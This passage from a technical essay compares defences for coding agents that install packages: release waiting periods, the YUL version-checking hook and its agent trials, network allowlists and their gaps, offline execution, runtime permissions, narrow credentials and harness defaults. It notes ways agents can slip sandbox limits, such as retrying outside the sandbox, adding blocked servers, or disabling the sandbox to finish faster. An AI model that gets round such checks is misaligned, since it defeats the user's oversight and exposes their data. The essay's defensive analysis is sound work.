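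Scanners and researchers often find malicious releases within hours, so a short delay before installing a new version can prevent an attack. Since version 11, released in April 2026, pnpm has refused by default to install any version less than 24 hours old. npm has had a similar setting, `min-release-age`, since February 2026, but it is off by default. Robert argues that for most projects this is the same as not having the setting.

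In July 2026, GitHub added a three-day wait to Dependabot, a tool that proposes dependency updates as pull requests. Dependabot still proposes security fixes immediately. The wait doesn't help if an agent runs an install command itself.

Waiting 24 hours to install new releases would have kept out the malicious axios releases and the fake cryptography library they depended on, which was less than a day old. It would not have stopped indexed-btree, which appeared in June but drew no public reports until September. Waiting also does not prevent telemetry that a maker intends to keep.

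Attacks would still be discovered if everyone waited, because automated scanners don't need victims to find them. They flagged the infected Tensorlake package within minutes, for example. A bigger problem with waiting is that it also delays urgent repairs. Tools therefore allow exceptions, but Robert points out that a package on the exception list loses the protection entirely.

### YUL and outdated versions

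Agents also install versions that are too old, because a model may reproduce a version number from its training data. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) describes a check that runs whenever an agent tries to change a manifest. The check is a hook, a program that the harness runs at a fixed point, so it doesn't depend on the model following an instruction.

YUL reads the proposed manifest before it is written to disk and looks up each package in its registry. If the manifest excludes the latest release or names a package that doesn't exist, YUL blocks the change and returns a correction, such as replacing version 1.26.4 of the numerical library NumPy with 2.5.4. The agent then tries again. YUL also checks versions named in install commands, but it allows `npm install react` because that command already fetches the latest release.

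The researchers wrote 60 programming tasks that never mentioned a dependency. Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in OpenCode, another harness, each ran every task three times with YUL and three times without it. Without YUL, Opus declared an outdated dependency version in 42 of 146 usable runs (29%) and DeepSeek in 54 of 139 (39%).

Much of this came from GitHub Actions, GitHub's system for automated builds. It has no install command that looks up versions, and both agents used an outdated version in all 30 GitHub Actions runs. Without those runs, the rates fall to 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek. Neither agent declared an outdated version in any npm or PyPI run.

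With YUL, the agent ended on the latest release in 39 of 42 outdated Opus runs (93%) and 52 of 54 DeepSeek runs (96%). In two of the Opus failures, YUL didn't recognise an unusual section of a Rust manifest, and in the third the agent kept an old version for compatibility. DeepSeek twice rejected YUL's advice as a possible prompt injection, meaning text planted to manipulate the model. The recommended versions were newer than DeepSeek's training data, and OpenCode didn't identify the message's source.

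YUL doesn't examine what a package does, so it protects against hidden side effects mainly by blocking invented names. Its central rule also conflicts with waiting periods. If an agent had pinned an older version of axios during the attack, YUL would have directed it to the malicious version. Sharma and colleagues regard waiting periods as a source of delay, because waiting leaves known vulnerabilities in place for longer.

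For ordinary updates, waiting a few days seems less risky than installing immediately. A malicious release can act as soon as it is installed, whereas most vulnerabilities do harm only if an attacker can reach the faulty code. To address both risks, a check could require the newest release that is at least three days old, with an exception for fixes to known vulnerabilities. It could run alongside the pre-installation check described earlier.

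### Opt-out variables for the whole environment

No single environment variable turns off every tool's telemetry, so a user has to set `DO_NOT_TRACK` and several others. This takes almost no effort, and legitimate work rarely depends on telemetry.

However, the variables only work if they are set before the software sends telemetry. In Claude Code's cloud service, users can store environment variables and write a setup script that installs packages. According to Anthropic, the script runs before the session sets those variables, so an opt-out stored only among them would not stop any telemetry sent during installation. The user also has to set the opt-out in the setup script.

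### Network allowlists

A network allowlist names the servers that code in a sandbox may contact. According to Anthropic, a command in Claude Code's local sandbox can reach the network only through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox that checks the requested server's name against the list. The restriction applies to every process the command starts, including those that run install scripts or Python startup files.

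An allowlist can therefore stop effects that nobody anticipated. CocoIndex's report to Scarf, an error report to Sentry and an upload to an experiment tracker would all fail unless the user had allowed those servers. Programs that ignore the proxy settings, including most database drivers, can't connect at all. In the earlier TypeORM example, the agent's test run could not have reached the shared database or dropped its `phone` column. The same restriction would also block an agent that had a good reason to use that database.

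The main weakness is that the proxy normally doesn't decrypt traffic, so it checks only the server's name and can't distinguish wanted from unwanted requests to the same server. For example, Hugging Face's site supplies models and also receives telemetry. npm's registry supplies packages and also accepts new ones, so an allowlist that permits installation also lets a worm with a stolen npm key publish infected packages.

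Shared storage services are a larger gap. The default list for Claude Code's cloud service includes `*.amazonaws.com`, which covers storage buckets belonging to any Amazon customer, including an attacker. The list also includes Datadog and Honeycomb, which collect monitoring data. Cursor's default list includes `*.googleapis.com`, but Cursor warns users against a pattern much narrower than `*.amazonaws.com`. That pattern covers Amazon storage in a single region, and allowing it would let a manipulated agent send data to every bucket there.

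According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, users of the cloud version of Codex can also limit its requests to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, the three types that normally only fetch information. This would stop the worm, because publishing to npm takes a PUT request. It wouldn't stop Hugging Face's telemetry, which uses HEAD, and malicious code can still send stolen data in the address of a GET request.

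### Installing online and running offline

Installing packages usually requires network access, but many programs don't need it afterwards. The cloud version of Codex installs packages in a setup phase with full internet access, then runs the agent offline by default. A library can still run code on import while the agent is offline, but it can't send data over the internet.

The two phases also differ in which keys are available. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex provides a cloud environment's secrets only during setup and removes them before the agent starts. This protects them from code that runs on import, but install scripts run during setup, when both the secrets and the network are available. In Claude Code's cloud service, stored environment variables are unavailable during setup, but later commands can read them while the network is on. The safest arrangement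 would keep valuable keys away from package code whenever the network is on.

Splitting the work this way requires someone to know the packages in advance. An agent that discovers halfway through a task that it needs a plotting library can't install it offline. Caching can also keep a malicious release in use for longer. Claude Code's cloud service saves the files left by a successful setup and reuses them for about seven days, so if the setup installed a malicious release, new sessions could keep using it for days after the registry had removed it.

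### Deno and Node permissions

Deno, an alternative to Node.js for running JavaScript, builds limits into the language runtime, the program that executes the code. According to Deno's *Permissions*, a program can't use sensitive parts of the system, such as files or the network, unless the user grants access. A user might start one like this:

```
deno run --allow-read=./data --allow-net=api.weather.example main.ts
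```

A library in this program could not read a key in the user's home folder or contact its maker's telemetry server. But Deno gives all code on the same thread the same permissions, so a user who lets the main program contact the weather service also lets every package on that thread contact it. Deno also loads the modules named in ordinary import lines without checking permissions, even if it has to download them.

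Node.js has a similar system that users must turn on with `--permission`. It then restricts access to files, the network, other processes and compiled modules, and separate flags restore each kind of access. Node.js' *Permissions* compares the system to a seat belt because it helps prevent trusted code from taking unintended actions, but malicious code can get around it. Users need a sandbox enforced from outside Node.js to contain malicious packages.

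Node's audit mode may be more useful than blocking for finding hidden side effects. With `--permission-audit`, the program runs normally and Node reports each action that the permissions would have blocked. A developer could record these reports to find a library's unexpected network connection and decide whether to allow it. Python has no comparable built-in system, so limits on Python programs have to come from the operating system or a container.

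### Short-lived and narrow credentials

A stolen credential does less damage if it expires quickly and grants few rights. GitHub says the most important step against recent supply-chain attacks is removing long-lived credentials from automated build systems. A short lifetime isn't enough by itself, though, since the credential stolen in the TanStack attack was short-lived.

Narrow permissions limit the damage even if an agent's credentials are stolen. According to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*, GitHub's agent can push code only to branches whose names begin with `copilot/`. In Claude Code's cloud service, the machine holds a limited credential, which a proxy exchanges for the user's real GitHub token. The proxy allows GitHub API requests only for the repositories attached to the session and blocks branch deletion.

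Claude Code's local sandbox can mask a key by giving the program a placeholder. The proxy replaces it with the real key only in requests to servers the user has chosen. A malicious package can copy the placeholder but can't use it elsewhere.

Masking a key doesn't prevent its misuse at an allowed destination. If the user masks a Weights & Biases key but allows connections to that service, the tracker can still upload an unwanted run. Preventing that requires a key that can't write to the team's workspace, or no key.

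### Defaults in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor

Claude Code's local sandbox is off by default. Once a user turns it on, commands can write only to the project and a few other folders, and the list of allowed servers starts empty. Commands can still read most of the disk, including files that contain keys, unless the user blocks those files. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the user has chosen otherwise.

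In Claude Code's auto mode with the sandbox on, the agent has to name any extra servers a command needs, and a second model reviews them together with the command. The permission lasts only for that command. This is a sensible compromise because the user doesn't have to maintain a long list of allowed servers. But if the sandbox refuses a connection to an unlisted server, the agent may add that server and run the command again.

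OpenAI's Codex has stricter default settings. On a user's computer, it runs commands without network access and lets them write only in the workspace. It has to ask before running a command that needs the network, such as an installation. If the user turns on network access in the settings, that access is unrestricted unless they also turn on a separate filter.

Cursor's *Run Modes* describes an approach between these two. The recommended default, Auto-review, runs commands in a sandbox when it can. The default network list covers package registries and common development sites. If the sandbox makes a command fail, the agent can ask to run it outside the sandbox, and a second model reviews the request. By default, the agent can also read files outside the project.

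Copilot's cloud agent works behind a firewall that allows access to common package registries. When the firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to the pull request with the server's address and the command that made the request. The warning might show a reviewer that a test command tried to send telemetry, which they couldn't have learned from the agent's code. However, GitHub notes that the firewall doesn't cover setup steps, where packages are often installed.

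The local Claude Code sandbox also doesn't cover some processes the harness starts, such as hooks and local servers that give the agent extra tools. It probably wouldn't have stopped the Vercel plugin from sending its reports. To cover these processes, a user has to run the whole harness in a container or another sandbox. Docker's *Default security posture* describes a sandbox that blocks all outgoing TCP connections, including ordinary web traffic, unless a rule allows them.

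### How the measures compare

The table shows what each measure does if the user sets it up correctly.

| Measure | Install scripts | Import-time code | Telemetry | Writes to shared services |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pinned versions with hashes | Keeps out scripts in new releases | Keeps out code in new releases | Keeps out only later additions | Keeps out only later additions |
| Waiting period | Stops attacks that others find in time | Stops attacks that others find in time | Little effect | Stops worms that others find in time |
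| YUL | Blocks nonexistent packages | Blocks nonexistent packages | No direct effect | No direct effect |
| npm 12's script approval | Blocks unapproved scripts | No effect | Blocks it only in install scripts | Blocks them only in install scripts |
| Opt-out variables | No effect on other actions | No effect on other actions | Stops it where the tool complies | Some trackers have an off switch |
| Network allowlist | Limits where they can connect | Limits where it can connect | Stops it unless the server is allowed | Stops them unless the server is allowed |
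| Installing online, running offline | Leaves them online | Prevents sending during the run | Stops it during the run | Stops remote writes during the run |
| Deno or Node permissions | Apply to the program, not its installation | Limit it; Node's don't hold against malice | Stop it if the network is off | Stop remote writes if the network is off |
| Narrow or masked credentials | Limit theft and misuse | Limit theft and misuse | Little effect | Block writes the key doesn't permit |

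None of the measures in the table prevents every effect, but they fail in different situations. For example, a network allowlist can contain an install script that a user approved by mistake, and pinning makes such a script less likely to arrive.

### The classifier under a strict setup

Three of the default network lists don't include Hugging Face's site: Claude Code's cloud list, Cursor's local list and Codex's "Common dependencies" list. Under any of them, the agent could install the review classifier's packages, but the program would fail when it tried to download the tokenizer.

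Allowing Hugging Face's site during the run would fix this, but it would also permit telemetry. A stricter setup downloads the model in advance. Suppose someone has prepared a file, `requirements.lock`, that lists exact versions and hashes of packages that are all at least a week old. The agent works in a new container with this sequence:

```
# INSTALLATION: network on, no private keys, no reviews
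export DO_NOT_TRACK=1
export HF_HUB_DISABLE_TELEMETRY=1
pip install --require-hashes --only-binary :all: -r requirements.lock
hf download distilbert-base-uncased

# EXECUTION: network off, reviews available
HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1 python classify.py
```

During installation, the allowlist contains only PyPI's servers and the Hugging Face servers that supply the model. `pip` installs wheels only, so it doesn't run any package's setup file. The reviews and the user's keys aren't in the container yet. The harness then turns the network off, adds `reviews.csv` and runs the same twelve lines.

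This prevents the telemetry and the upload to the team's workspace. The tracker's package isn't on the list, and the program has no key for the tracker and can't reach its server. A library that ignores the opt-out variables still can't send anything during the run.

Several effects remain:

- PyPI and Hugging Face receive the download requests, including the container's network address and the names of the packages or model.
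- The `hf` command starts Python, so any startup files in the installed packages run while the network is on. Malicious code there would find no reviews or private keys, but it could change the installed files or use Hugging Face's site to fetch more code.
- During the run, `datasets` stores a processed copy of the reviews in a cache folder. No line of the program mentions this copy, and it stays there until someone deletes the cache or the container.
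- A malicious library could read the reviews, damage the trained model or change the printed score. Turning the network off doesn't prevent any of this.

The agent also reads the program's output. If the agent adds a line that prints misclassified reviews, the harness sends that text to the company that runs the model. A sandbox around the program can't prevent that transfer, because the harness still needs its own connection.

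The setup also takes work, because someone has to prepare the package list, find out which servers the download uses, and repeat the first phase if the agent needs another library. This effort makes sense for confidential customer reviews but may not be worthwhile for a public practice dataset.

### Messages already sent and programs that notice the sandbox

Agents still need network limits even with tools that undo changes, because a rollback can't recall a message that a program has already sent. Wu and colleagues give this as the reason YoloFS, with harm in 21.2% of tasks, did slightly worse on SABER than no approval system. Caper avoids the problem by testing commands offline.

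A program that shows no side effects in an offline test may still have them online. A library that can't reach its server may silently discard its report, and malicious code may wait until it detects a normal computer. Wu and colleagues suggest a proxy that records each request and returns a placeholder response. This would reveal more attempted connections, but a program that needs a real response, such as a model file, might still stop before its later effects occur.

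### Strict or convenient defaults

The best reason to make defaults strict is that most users probably never change them. A protection that users have to find and turn on mainly helps those who already know about the danger. For example, a user who asked an agent for a chart has no particular reason to look up package waiting periods.

But strict limits often break legitimate work. Docker doesn't run inside Claude Code's local sandbox. On Macs, Git over SSH, a common way to connect to a code server, also fails there, and common tools for managing cloud services may fail too. Anthropic's usual remedy is to exclude the affected commands from the sandbox, so they run with the user's full access. In some modes, an existing rule that allows a command also approves retrying it outside the sandbox. A user tired of failures may exclude far more commands than necessary and end up with less protection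 than a moderate default would have given.

Published research doesn't show how many people do this, so it can't settle the dispute for every measure. But some measures disrupt much less work than others. Very few tasks need a package released in the last 24 hours, so pnpm's default of blocking such packages seems right, and npm should probably adopt it. Few programs need to read a user's login keys, so it's hard to justify leaving them readable when they can be masked or blocked.

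Network access is harder to restrict because many programs have a good reason to use it. Blocking it for every command would lead to constant requests for exceptions. An allowlist of package registries, with a clear request for each additional server, would interrupt people less. Broad storage patterns such as `*.amazonaws.com` are a poor default, even if removing them breaks some builds, because users can add the specific buckets they need.

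Coding agents can make strict settings less tedious, since an agent can read an error, identify the blocked server and ask for access to that server alone. But turning off the sandbox may be the quickest way for the agent to finish its task, so the user or a separate reviewer should decide whether to relax a limit. The request should name the server or file involved, because they can't tell what they are allowing from a request to "run outside the sandbox".
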